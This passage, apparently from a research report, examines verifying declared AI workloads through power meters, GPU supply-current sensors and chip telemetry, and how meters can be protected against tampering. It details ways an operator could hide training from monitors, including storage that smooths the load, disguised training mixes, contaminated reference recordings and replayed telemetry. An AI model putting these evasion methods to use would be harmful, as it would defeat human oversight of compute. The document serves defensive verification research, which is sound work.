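The meters need a common clock. If two meters' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, a 1 Hz power rhythm that two racks share perfectly still gives a correlation of 0.95. If the clocks differ by half a second, one rack's power appears to rise as the other's falls. The verifier can correct a constant error by trying different time offsets, but not an error that keeps changing.

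### The rack's input and its internal bus

Storage inside the rack can flatten the power at the rack's input, as NVIDIA's test showed. The way the storage connects determines where the swinging current still flows.

| Where the storage sits | Where power is smooth | Where it still swings | Where a sensor could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate unit ahead of the rack | Supply from the row to the unit | Cable from the unit to the rack | Around that cable, outside the rack |
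| Inside the power supplies | The rack's alternating-current input | Outputs of the power supplies and the whole bus | On the supply outputs or the bus |
| In its own shelf, joined to the bus through a converter | The rack's input and the outputs of the power supplies | The bus between the shelf and the servers, and the shelf's own connection | On the branches to the servers, or on the shelf's connection |
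| Wired directly across the bus | The rack's input, if the bus voltage may vary | The branches to the servers | On those branches, or a voltmeter on the bus |

The Stanford prototype is a unit upstream of the rack, which is the easiest case for an inspector because they wouldn't have to open the rack. Inspectors would have the same access if the storage were in a "sidecar", a cabinet that converts power for the racks beside it.

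NVIDIA's GB300 has its capacitors inside the power supplies. If several power supplies feed the bus at different heights, no single point on the bus carries all of the rack's current. A sensor at one point would still show how the power draw of the servers it covers rises and falls, which is enough to recognise training but not to measure the rack's total energy use.

The separate battery shelf is the layout most likely to mislead an inspector. Song and colleagues describe battery interfaces inside racks that pass power in both directions and respond in less than a millisecond. With such a shelf, the power supplies can deliver a constant current while the battery covers the variation in load. A sensor on the supplies' outputs would then record a flat load, even though it is on the direct-current side of the rack. An agreement requiring "a meter on the internal bus" would therefore have to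 specify which side of the battery's connection the meter goes on.

A voltmeter can still detect the training workload's power swings when capacitors are wired directly across the bus, because a capacitor absorbs energy only when its voltage rises. Absorbing the 8.9 kJ that one training cycle requires in a 130 kW rack, while a 48 V bus sags by no more than 5%, would take about 79 farads (calculated), which would require supercapacitors. If the power supplies hold the voltage constant, the capacitors exchange almost no energy and the swings pass through to the rack's input.

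A bus sensor would detect the one-second cycle but miss the microsecond-to-millisecond disturbances that Mohammadi and colleagues say the server boards' own capacitors absorb.

Fitting a sensor to the bus is practical but awkward. A 130 kW rack draws about 2,700 A at 48 V, but about 160 A at the 800 V that newer designs use, which is much easier to measure. The sensor also has to respond to steady and slowly changing current, which many probes don't. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a coil that picks up only variations faster than 34 Hz. That was enough for the fast fluctuations in a single GPU's supply, but the same coil on a rack's bus would not register a 1 Hz swing directly.

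Operators may object to any work inside the rack. Mughees and colleagues warn that adding active electronics to a rack creates new ways for it to fail. A sensor that clips around a conductor adds less risk than one that interrupts the circuit.

If inspectors can only reach the inputs, metering each rack separately and comparing the readings may still help. Suppose 100 racks train in step, each behind a filter with a 10-second time constant. The ripple that remains on their inputs adds up to about 26 kW (root mean square). A single meter covering all 100 racks, with noise of 0.5% of its reading, would have about 58 kW of noise. With a separate meter of the same quality on each rack, the errors would partly cancel if they were independent, leaving about 6 kW of noise in the total.

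### Metering the battery itself

Kimpson and colleagues point out that another option is to meter the battery's own connection. To flatten a training load, a battery must charge and discharge in time with it, so this meter records the rhythm that is missing upstream.

The next table shows this calculation for one 130 kW rack whose power falls by 30%. The chips compute for 0.65 seconds and communicate for 0.35 seconds. The calculation ignores losses.

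| Metering point | While computing | While communicating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream of the store | 130 kW | 91 kW | 116.4 kW |
| On the store (charging is positive) | −13.7 kW | +25.4 kW | 0 |
| Upstream, with complete smoothing | 116.4 kW | 116.4 kW | 116.4 kW |
| Upstream, with only 4.7 kJ of storage | 122.8 kW | 104.4 kW | 116.4 kW |

The reading on the store has the same 39 kW swing as the load, but inverted and centred on zero. Real losses would raise the average slightly above zero, to about 1 kW if the store returned 90% of its energy. The last row uses the capacity of the GB300's capacitors and assumes ideal control. Even with ideal control, about 47% of the swing would remain on the rack's input.

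An operator can't hide a rhythm in the load from both an upstream meter and a meter on the battery. At every frequency, the variation in the load equals the variation upstream minus the variation in the power flowing into the battery, so either the upstream or the battery variation must be at least half as large as the load's. The operator could make the battery's power fluctuate at random to mask the rhythm, but the same fluctuations would appear upstream and cancel when the verifier subtracted one reading from the other. The subtraction works only if the meters are synchronised and the verifier knows about every storage device and generator behind the upstream meter.

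At a site whose only storage is a large battery near the grid connection, two meters could therefore be enough to calculate the whole site's load, without any instrument in the computing halls. The *EasyRider* prototype shows the principle on a small scale. In one test, its developers recorded power upstream, at the rack and at the battery, and the battery's power accounted for the difference between the other two.

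A meter on the battery also improves the energy balance. If it sits where the battery's converter joins the supply, it records the stored energy and the losses together, so the verifier doesn't have to accept the operator's figure for losses. But it needs careful calibration, because a constant error of 0.1 MW would add up to 72 MWh over 30 days.

Metering the batteries is least practical when storage is spread out. A site with thousands of rack batteries has thousands of connections to meter, and the capacitors inside a power supply have no external connection. The readings can also be ambiguous. A rhythm in charging and discharging could come from permitted fine-tuning, and other changes could come from services the battery provides to the grid. If the meter shows that the battery is idle, however, the verifier can rely on the upstream meter.

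### Measurements from racks and servers

Fairly few measurements of rack power have been published, and most were sampled too slowly to show a training cycle. A chip in each of Meta's power supplies reports a new power value every 100 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for the line tracker, but the supply then averages the values over a second. In one benchmark run on a GB200 rack, Ardestani and colleagues sampled power every three seconds.

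Researchers connected an oscilloscope to a rack's input to check the power supplies' readings, which run too high. An oscilloscope is too intrusive to use across a whole site, so they corrected the readings with data from the panels that feed several racks. For each minute, the 70th percentile of the power supplies' readings came closest to the panel's figure. That correction suits power planning, but it discards the order of the readings within each minute, so it can't be used to find a rhythm in the power draw.

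Vercellino and colleagues measured the power of H100 servers ten times per second. While 16 of the servers trained an image generator, their combined power swung between about 12 kW and 48 kW. A rack typically holds 8 to 12 such servers, so 16 would fill about two racks. The 75% drop is much deeper than the 30% in Ko and Zhu's model, but it occurred mainly in evaluation phases rather than in the training cycle. In these phases, the program tests the unfinished model by having it generate images.

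Evaluation phases might still help a verifier. A rack filter with a 30-second time constant would pass most of a change that lasts several minutes, so these breaks could be visible on the rack's input even if the one-second cycle isn't. But serving load also changes over minutes, and large training runs may schedule their evaluations differently from this benchmark.

These server readings come from software that has an error of about 5% for the GPUs. The software leaves out fans, network equipment and conversion losses, so an external meter on the same servers would give higher values.

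### What racks and batteries already report

A large site already collects rack readings for its own purposes. At Meta, the polling system Nexu gathers them over standard industrial protocols such as Modbus and passes them to the software that controls power limits. It can read critical equipment as often as every three seconds. The delay is usually under a second, but in rare cases it is about 4.5 seconds. These readings are much too slow to compare racks within a training cycle.

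Ardestani and colleagues describe readings from power supplies and panels, but not from battery shelves. A controlled battery has to track its state of charge, so that data exists. It could help calculate the energy balance, but an update every five seconds, as in the Stanford prototype, is too slow to show the rhythm of the workload's power draw. Data formats may also differ between manufacturers, since Mughees and colleagues say the industry still needs a vendor-neutral standard. All of this data reaches the verifier through the operator's software, and a later section discusses whether it can be trusted.

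### The closest test so far

There appears to be no published test of detecting AI training from a rack's power. The closest known experiment, described in *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020), used an ordinary supercomputer. It was meant to help administrators notice misuse, such as mining cryptocurrency on a publicly funded machine. Copos and Peisert put one meter on the supply to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded 120 values per second. They then ran 12 scientific programs 50 times each and trained a classifier to recognise each program from the electrical current.

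For some programs, up to 97% of the classifier's identifications were correct, and it found 95% of the runs, even when other jobs shared the rack. Results for other programs were only modest. One meter can therefore provide useful information about several jobs at once, without a sensor in every server.

The result doesn't transfer directly to AI training. Copos and Peisert did the work between 2015 and 2017, on servers without GPUs. Each program ran with the same input every time, which made it easier to recognise. They also left out users who deliberately disguise their programs. Kimpson criticises power studies on supercomputers in general for the same omission. His own experiments include an operator who hides training, but he measured the supply to a single GPU, where no other rack equipment shares the sensor.

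## What sensors at the individual accelerator reveal

A sensor on one accelerator's supply avoids most of the problems of meters further upstream. Cooling pumps and neighbouring jobs don't affect its reading, and the site battery, the UPS and the rack's storage are all upstream of it. It can also pick up brief details of the computation that average out when thousands of chips share a meter. Researchers have tested readings at this level from an external probe that the verifier owns and from the chip's own telemetry.

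### A coil around the supply cable

The external probe is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable without cutting into it. A changing current in the cable creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil. The voltage is proportional to the current's rate of change, so a circuit has to add it up over time to recover the current. A perfectly steady current induces no voltage, so the coil can't detect it.

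Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and later Kimpson, clamped a coil around the auxiliary supply of an Nvidia H200 NVL, a GPU on a card that plugs into a server. The coil responds to variations in current between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, but misses the current that the card draws through its slot. It doesn't measure voltage or the steady part of the current either, so a verifier can't use it to calculate the power or total energy needed for an energy balance check.

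The 34 Hz limit also rules out measuring the iteration cadence directly, the way the facility detector does. If the coil's response falls off like a simple filter's, about 3% of a 1 Hz swing gets through (calculated). But the current also fluctuates hundreds or thousands of times a second while the chip works, and the strength of these fluctuations changes from one stage of the work to the next. Both studies track this strength, called the envelope, by taking the root mean square of the current over 2-millisecond frames. The envelope can rise and fall once a second even though the coil barely responds to changes that slow. Some of the features Gargiulo and Kulp calculate describe how the envelope repeats, so part of the cadence may still reach their detector.

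### The phases of a training step

Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update then applies the changes. Serving needs only the forward pass, so the other two phases distinguish training from serving.

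The optimizer update is the easiest phase to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit its speed, because the update moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic. The current fluctuates less during this phase than in the others, and with a different mix of frequencies.

Frequencies above 20 kHz account for only about 1.5% of the signal's spectral power during the update and less than 0.5% in the other phases. The differences between phases are clearest below 200 Hz, so a verifier doesn't need an especially fast instrument. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from about 10 million readings per second to 38,000, their detector's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

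### Classifying five seconds of current

The main dataset contains 930 five-second traces. They cover 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during serving and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, image filtering and an idle GPU. The detector is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It first determines whether a trace shows AI work and then whether that work is training. None of its 30 features depends on the size of the signal, so an operator can't evade detection just by running the chip at lower power.

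The detector correctly classified 97% of traces from models it had not seen before. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. However, the serving traces cover only prompt processing, not text generation, which takes up much of a real server's time and loads the chip differently.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of disguised training. The four disguises spread out the most recognisable parts of a training step or hide them among other work. They slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. To simulate a disguise the verifier hasn't anticipated, the researchers tested the detector on each disguise in turn after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises. For the hardest, which mixes a light form of fine-tuning into a lot of serving, the detection rate was between 48%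 and 88% (a 95% confidence interval). When the detector had been trained on the disguise but not on the model, the range was 86% to 100%, so an unfamiliar disguise reduces detection more than an unfamiliar model does.

The hardest disguise works because its updates are so brief that they barely affect features averaged over five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single dip in the envelope:

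D = 1 − min(e₂₀) / median(e)

Here e is the envelope, and e₂₀ is its 20-millisecond moving average. D is close to zero if the fluctuations stay equally strong throughout. For the hardest disguise, D was typically about 0.68, and the rule's threshold was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on how the researchers had trained the detector. An idle chip also produces a dip, but the signal remaining in it is mostly high-frequency noise, so the rule requires more than half of the spectral power in the dip to be below 10 kHz.

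With this rule, the detector caught at least 98% of the traces with the hardest disguise. The researchers set the threshold so that the rule caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but the rule did cause some on recordings they hadn't used to set the threshold. They also designed the rule after seeing which disguise defeated the detector. An operator who knew about the rule would look for a way around it, and nobody has tested how well that would work.

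### Learning only the declared work

A classifier needs examples of training, preferably including the disguises an operator might use. Kimpson tested a signature check that needs no such examples. The verifier records the current that the operator's own chip draws while running the declared work, and later flags any current that doesn't resemble the recording.

The recordings total 23.4 hours from one H200 NVL running a small language model. The declared work consists of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to five-second windows of this work. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer splits and get higher scores.

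The verifier then needs a threshold score, which comes from separate recordings of declared work:

τ = the score that 5% of these windows exceed

The reference therefore has two parts: the fit, from which the detector learns what declared work looks like, and the threshold set, which determines how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of each kind of disguised training, although it had been given no examples of any of them. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when the chip was idle.

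Kimpson also ran the check continuously over a separate day of recordings and raised an alarm whenever it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. The windows overlapped, with a new one starting every second. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden in declared serving, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

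These results have several limits. The delay comes from only 141 episodes, because in the other 47 an alarm was already active when training began. All the episodes used the same type of disguise, in which training and serving take turns. Almost all of the 8.8 hours was idle time. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, but the test included only 28 minutes of it, too little to rule out a rate of six an hour. The margin was also small. In the disguised run that most resembled declared work, training and serving shared the chip at the same time, and the lowest score was 0.658. The threshold was 0.629, and Kimpson estimates that different calibration recordings could have raised it to as much as 0.641.

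An alarm from this check means only that the work wasn't declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, and it flagged training that discarded every update just as reliably as real training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### Incomplete and contaminated references

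Whether the signature check works depends on the recordings in its reference. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure. A loud failure causes alarms during declared work, so the verifier notices it. In a silent failure, the check misses hidden training without causing such alarms.

| Change to the reference | What the check misses | What the verifier notices |
|---|---|---|
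| None | None of the 188 episodes | One false alarm |
| Idle and prompt reading missing from both parts | Nothing, but it is in alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Constant alarms |
| Idle and prompt reading missing from the fit, but idle present in the threshold set | All 188 episodes | Nothing |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | The disguised run closest to declared work | Nothing |
| Training makes up 7% of the fit | Ordinary full fine-tuning | Nothing |

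The third row could result from an honest mistake. The detector was not trained on idle chips, so idle windows get very high scores. Those windows also help set the threshold, so they raise it from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

An operator could also contaminate the reference by training while the verifier records it. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, so it rises into the range of training scores once training makes up about 5% of the windows used to set it. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 training windows to the original 340 was enough, which is 90 seconds of training (calculated). If training enters the data used to fit the detector, the detector learns to treat it as normal. The amount needed depends on the kind of training. When training made up 7% of the fitting data, the check no longer flagged ordinary full fine-tuning, but it still flagged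 every window of a lighter kind.

A verifier can test the monitor by having the chip run some known training. This test exposes the mistake in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. But it doesn't expose the contaminated threshold set, because ordinary training scores well above the raised threshold and still sets off the alarm. To catch that problem, the test has to use training that resembles declared work as closely as the hidden training does. The verifier therefore needs examples of disguised training to check the monitor, even though building it doesn't require them.

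Kimpson mainly recommends that inspectors witness the recording under conditions in which the operator can't train. They should also spread the recording over several days, because a short reference from one session flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own session. Inspectors who verify nuclear warheads against a template similarly have to establish first that the template came from a real warhead.

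### Choosing between the two methods

Kimpson also fitted a version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to the monitored chip's recordings. It did nearly as well as the signature check, although it caught only 76% of the windows in the weakest run of one disguise. On the test day, it raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation and none during undeclared non-AI work.

Classifiers trained on other recordings were less reliable. Kimpson rebuilt two of them from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and applied them to three runs in which training and serving shared the chip. The one trained on traces of disguised training detected all three runs but also labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one run completely. Differences in equipment may explain some of this, since Kimpson's version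 reached only 91% accuracy on the original traces.

Neither method can be trusted on permitted work that is new to it. The signature check is therefore better suited to agreements that oblige the operator to declare every workload, because the verifier can then record each one. It would suit a cloud provider much less, because customers keep changing what they run. Kimpson used a single small model and did not test how quickly the reference would have to grow at a site that serves many models.

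### Telemetry from the chip itself

Nvidia's GPUs also provide readings of their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and how busy the chip is. They were taken once per second, which is too slow to follow a 1 Hz cadence and far too slow to show the phases of a step. The paper's classifier relies instead on changes over several seconds and on relationships between the readings, such as whether power and memory use rise together.

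They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and tried 20 families of disguises over five rounds. The classifier was 98.2% accurate across the whole collection and averaged 92.2% against disguises it hadn't seen. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite 98.2% as the average for unseen disguises. In the hardest case, the detection rate was 42.6%. That disguise again mixed light fine-tuning with other work, and its designers had been able to study the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier.

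The false-alarm rate was about 3% for each 30-second window. On a chip that never trained, this rate would produce nearly 90 false alarms a day (calculated), so a verifier would have to combine windows, as with the facility detector.

This study covers much more hardware than the work with coils. When workloads were undisguised, a classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. Rahman and Tajdari also tested training that ran on up to eight GPUs at once, and caught at least 99.6% of it even when it was disguised. Traffic between the chips gave the classifier additional information.

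One argument is that energy will be the hardest thing to disguise, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. But an operator could keep total energy use the same by training on less text. If the argument is right, energy measurements would limit how much training an operator can hide, but they might not detect every hidden run.

All of this assumes that the operator can't forge the readings, but the operator controls them unless the hardware prevents it. An external meter provides a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a cheap power-measuring socket and ran 49 workloads. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the socket measured 68 to 80 W more than the GPU reported. For several disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 W because they kept the CPU busy, and the GPU's telemetry doesn't include the CPU's power use.

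### What storage downstream of the sensor could hide

The card's own capacitors and voltage regulators are downstream of the coil. They were in place during the tests, so the signal survives the normal smoothing on an H200 card. They may also be one reason so little of the signal lies above 20 kHz. An operator could try adding more capacitors between the coil and the chip.

The formula from the section on smoothing gives the energy the capacitors would have to hold. The table is for a circuit board with two GPUs that draws 4,800 W from a 50 V supply, assuming that its power drops by 30% for 35% of each cycle. The last column gives the capacitance that could flatten this swing while the voltage sags by no more than 5%. All the figures are calculated.

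| Frequency of the swing | Energy to store | Capacitance at 50 V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 328 J | 2.7 farads |
| 34 Hz | 9.6 J | 79 millifarads |
| 200 Hz | 1.6 J | 13 millifarads |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.33 J | 2.7 millifarads |
| 20,000 Hz | 0.016 J | 0.13 millifarads |

Hiding a kilohertz signal takes very little energy. A handful of ordinary capacitors can store a third of a joule, although in this example they would have to handle a current that swings by nearly 30 A. They would also need an inductor or a converter between them and the supply, or the fluctuating current would still flow through the cable. Hiding the differences below 200 Hz takes several times as much capacitance but is still feasible.

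As with the facility detector, weakening the signal might not prevent detection, because a filter shrinks the fluctuations in every phase and the dip in the envelope could remain visible. But the filter would also change the mix of frequencies, so a classifier trained without it could make errors. A signature check would probably raise alarms on declared work if the operator added capacitors after the reference recording, but capacitors installed from the start would be part of the signature. These are inferences, because there appears to be no published test with extra storage downstream of a coil.

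The 1 Hz cadence is much harder to hide at the individual accelerator. Hiding it would take a bank of supercapacitors, which would be difficult to fit unnoticed into a crowded server. This is a reason to add a sensor that responds to slow currents, such as a Hall-effect sensor, which measures the magnetic field itself instead of its rate of change. An operator would then have to hide both the cadence and the faster details.

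Extra capacitors on the board would hardly affect telemetry that arrives once a second, because a third of a joule is less than a ten-thousandth of the energy the example board uses in a second.

### Finding a cable to clamp

The card in these experiments has its own supply cable, but most chips in large AI data centers don't. In servers built around the H100 or H200, the GPUs typically share a baseboard. Lenovo's *GPU baseboard cable routing* shows two power cables running from a distribution board to the left and right of that baseboard. Coils around both cables would measure all the GPUs on the baseboard together.

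In GB200 and GB300 racks, the direct-current bus is a vertical metal bus bar. Norton's *Case Study* (2025), a presentation by an NVIDIA engineer, lists the bar's rating as 1,400 A and shows four GPUs and two CPUs in each compute tray. A cable connects the bus bar to a distribution board inside the tray, and BizLink's *GB-NVL72 BzLisa250S to BzW2B* lists one such cable rated at 12 kW. A coil around this cable would measure the current to the whole tray. Further downstream, there may be no cable. Lenovo, for example, describes a related GB200 design with 12 V bus bars that technicians screw into place. A flexible coil can loop around a bar only if there is a gap behind it.

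The new tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has two cables, one of them for power, while the old one had 50 or 60, according to NVIDIA's head of hardware engineering in Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables*. Cables slow assembly and tend to fail, so NVIDIA has replaced most of them with a circuit board across the middle of the tray.

The remaining power connection could still be useful to an inspector. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that internal cables carry 50 V from the back of the tray to a distribution board at the front and to two other boards, each with two GPUs and one processor. A coil around the branch to one of these two boards, if it fits, would measure two GPUs, which is closer to a single chip than the GB200 tray allows. But the processor shares the board's 4,800 W with the GPUs and can speed up when they need less, which might partly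 fill the dips in power that the verifier is looking for. Measuring one GPU alone would require a sensor on the board, under the metal plate that cools it, so the manufacturer would probably have to build the sensor in.

The trend isn't encouraging for clamp-on sensors. Tom's Hardware reports that the tray for Rubin Ultra, the following generation, also has almost no cables.

### From one chip to a data center

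Current hardware would require one coil around the shared supply of several GPUs, but nobody has published a test of this setup. If two GPUs work on the same training job, their updates should roughly coincide, as the power peaks did at Meta's site. A 20-millisecond dip would probably still be visible in the combined signal, but kilohertz details would blur. If one GPU trains while the other serves users, the dip would be shallower.

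Both coil studies used an H200 NVL hosted by Amodo Design, so they provide little evidence of how signals differ between chips. The models were also small. The largest in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings has 21 billion parameters, and Kimpson's has 168 million. Neither study includes the communication phase of a frontier training run. Every training trace that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded contains at least one complete update, but steps in a frontier run may take longer, and if a step took more than five seconds, some windows would contain no complete update.

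False alarms increase with the number of sensors. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at the same rate 10,000 sensors would raise more than 1,100 an hour (calculated). A verifier could compare sensors, as with racks, to identify a large training run, which should set off thousands of them within seconds, while most false alarms would be scattered. A hidden job on a handful of chips would be much harder to distinguish from false alarms.

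## How each meter can be protected against tampering

The detection results in earlier sections all assume that the operator can't interfere with the meter. At a real site, that assumption holds only if four conditions are met.

| What has to hold | How it can fail | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The meter is genuine and accurate | Someone swaps, alters or miscalibrates it | Trusted manufacture, seals, test loads |
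| Its readings reach the verifier unaltered | Someone forges, replays, delays or deletes data | Signed readings, logs that inspectors collect on site |
| All the power that the chips use passes the meter | An undeclared cable or generator supplies some of it | Inspection, heat measurements, an energy balance check |
| Nothing added downstream changes what the meter registers | Undeclared storage or other equipment smooths or masks the load | A register of storage, inspection, step tests |

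Good meter design can satisfy the conditions on the meter and its data, but it doesn't affect the other two, which depend on how the site is wired. Even a perfect, sealed meter misses power that arrives through an undeclared cable, and people who steal electricity often wire around the meter. If the operator hides a battery in the computing hall, the meter correctly records a steady draw while the computers' consumption varies.

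The readings may not show which condition has failed. Kimpson and colleagues' model of a facility meter combines the instrument's own noise and the interference from equipment behind it into a single term. If a record were unexpectedly noisy, a verifier would have to visit the site to find out whether the meter was faulty or the operator had connected equipment that interfered with the readings.

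### Seals, enclosures and ownership

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of protection. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. A tamper-resistant device makes attacks too expensive for some of the relevant attackers, and a tamper-proof device makes attacks impossible for all of them. A tamper-respondent device reacts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its secret keys.

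How much protection a meter needs depends on what the operator is willing to risk. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a classification in which "covert" adversaries spend heavily on attacks but want to avoid being caught, while "open" adversaries don't mind being caught. Tamper evidence works well against covert adversaries but can't stop open ones, although the verifier can still tell from broken seals that something is wrong.

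O'Gara and colleagues describe several enclosures that go beyond a simple seal. One has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls and detects a break in any of them. Another fills the box with radio waves and monitors how they reflect. A third derives its secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so opening the box destroys the key even when the power is off. These designs are hard to use with AI chips because the enclosure has to let out a lot of heat. A power meter produces very little heat, so it should be much easier to enclose.

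False alarms also do less harm in a separate meter. A tamper-respondent enclosure around a chip can interrupt training if it reacts by mistake, while a meter that deletes its key only stops producing valid readings. However, an operator could trigger the deletion deliberately and blame a fault, so an agreement would need a rule for gaps in the readings, such as requiring a second meter on the same conductor or setting a short deadline for replacement.

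The seal also has to cover the point where the sensor meets the conductor. Otherwise, someone could move a clamp-on sensor to a different cable without opening the meter.

Operators also have reason to distrust the meters, which could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that all parties use one simple, open-source design that each has vetted. The operator could scan the meters before installation, take apart a random sample and watch the manufacturing. The verifier would do its own vetting and buy from suppliers it trusts. Both sides would also need a record of who held each meter between the factory and the site, because a seal can't show whether someone swapped the meter before it was sealed.

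None of this guarantees a secure meter. The same paper acknowledges that dedicated security hardware has a poor track record. It argues only that such devices face fewer problems than AI chips do, because they are simpler and their makers can put security ahead of speed.

Using existing equipment, such as the utility's meter or a phasor measurement unit, would save money but complicate custody, because the owner has to be able to open, repair and recalibrate it. If the operator is a state, the utility may answer to the same government. The verifier could leave the existing instrument in place and fit its own sensor to the same conductor, which would give two independent readings to compare. If both parties have to share a sensor, the verifier needs to copy and sign the sensor's output before it passes through anyone else's equipment.

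### Testing a meter with a known load

A sealed meter can still drift or be inaccurate from the start. An inspector can check it by connecting a known load, such as a bank of heating resistors, and seeing whether the reading rises by the right amount.

This check works best when the test load is a large share of what the meter measures. A 50 kW load bank is easy to see on the meter of a 130 kW rack. At the grid connection of a 100 MW site, it would add only 0.05% to the reading, too little to distinguish from the site's ordinary fluctuations. For that meter, inspectors could instead put a freshly calibrated instrument on the same conductor for a few days and compare the two records.

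Testing a meter only finds faults that affect its reading of the test load, so that load should also change at the speed the verifier wants to measure. A meter altered to average over one second will read a steady load correctly but remove a 1 Hz variation. Switching the resistors on and off once a second would expose the alteration. Kimpson found a similar limit when he used known training to check his monitor. The test revealed an error in the monitor's reference recordings but missed deliberate contamination.

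### Getting the readings to the verifier

The usual way to protect data in transit is a digital signature. The meter signs each batch of readings, along with the time and a serial number, using a private key that nobody can copy. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the batch came from that meter and hasn't been changed since. The serial numbers reveal missing batches. They also stop an operator from resubmitting last week's readings to hide suspicious ones, because the serial numbers on those batches have already been used.

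A signature protects the data only from the point at which the meter signs them, so a meter with its sensor around the wrong cable will produce false readings with valid signatures. O'Gara and colleagues likewise point out that the output of a security module on a chip can't be trusted if someone has corrupted the input, even if the module processed it correctly.

The meters' time stamps also need protection, especially for comparisons between racks, because these fail if the clocks disagree by a large fraction of a second. An operator might try to disturb a meter's clock by altering its temperature or power supply, or by sending it a false time signal. Comparing the meters' clocks with each other would reveal tampering that affected only some of them, but not a false signal that reached them all.

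Signed readings could be sent over the operator's network without losing their integrity, but the operator may not want them to leave the site, since detailed power records can reveal information about its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests following the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site under the supervision of the facility's owner, who may examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions. The paper adds that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected party accompany the inspectors at all times.

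If the verifier reads the logs only during site visits, an operator could complete a short hidden job, or much of a long one, between two visits. A sealed computer at the site could give the verifier answers sooner by analysing the readings and sending out only an alarm or an all-clear, but both sides would have to vet this extra device.

Electricity billing doesn't yet offer a ready-made system for protecting meter data against tampering. Andrii Garanin, an executive at the energy company Silicon Foundation, argued in a Utility Dive opinion piece that data centers should make their power data timestamped, tamper-evident and open to third-party checks. According to him, the technology exists but there is no shared standard, and grid operators often settle missed commitments financially about 30 days later. He works on software for energy markets, so he has an interest in the idea. Still,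 grid operators and AI verifiers might well be able to use the same standard.

### Why readings from the operator's equipment need more protection

The operator's software handles a GPU's power readings before anyone else receives them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could report values the chip never measured, or replay a recording of permitted work while running something else. A better classifier wouldn't catch the replay, because the recorded readings came from real permitted work.

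Readings from power supplies have the same weakness. Meta's polling system collects them using protocols that include Modbus, which in its basic form has no way to prove where a message came from. Any computer that relays the readings could change them before they reach the verifier.

The proposed remedy is attested telemetry, in which the hardware signs its readings. O'Gara and colleagues describe most of the requirements. Today's chips count operations and memory transfers, but users can reset the counters, so the chip would need secure meters that users can't reset. The totals would also have to survive a loss of power. One design keeps the running total in fast memory and uses a capacitor to save it to permanent memory when the power fails. The chip would also need a private key, ideally one that it generates itself and never releases, and a public registry would link the matching public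 key to that chip.

The path from the power sensor to the component that signs its readings also needs protection, because a secure key does not help if an attacker can alter a reading before it is signed. Someone also has to show that the firmware, the built-in software that reads the sensor, is the approved version.

Some of this protection already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 carries keys fused into it at manufacture, starts only with signed firmware, and produces reports that another processor can check. These reports can show that a chip is genuine and which firmware it is running, but signing a continuous record of its power use would take further work. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs at once, and the paper says this protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had said a later generation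 would add that.

O'Gara and colleagues note that the secure areas on today's chips aren't designed to withstand an owner with unsupervised access to the hardware, and here the owner is the party being checked. Kimpson and colleagues state that attested monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant paths for its readings do not yet exist. A verifier would also have to trust the chip's designer, which may be difficult if the designer and the operator are in the same country.

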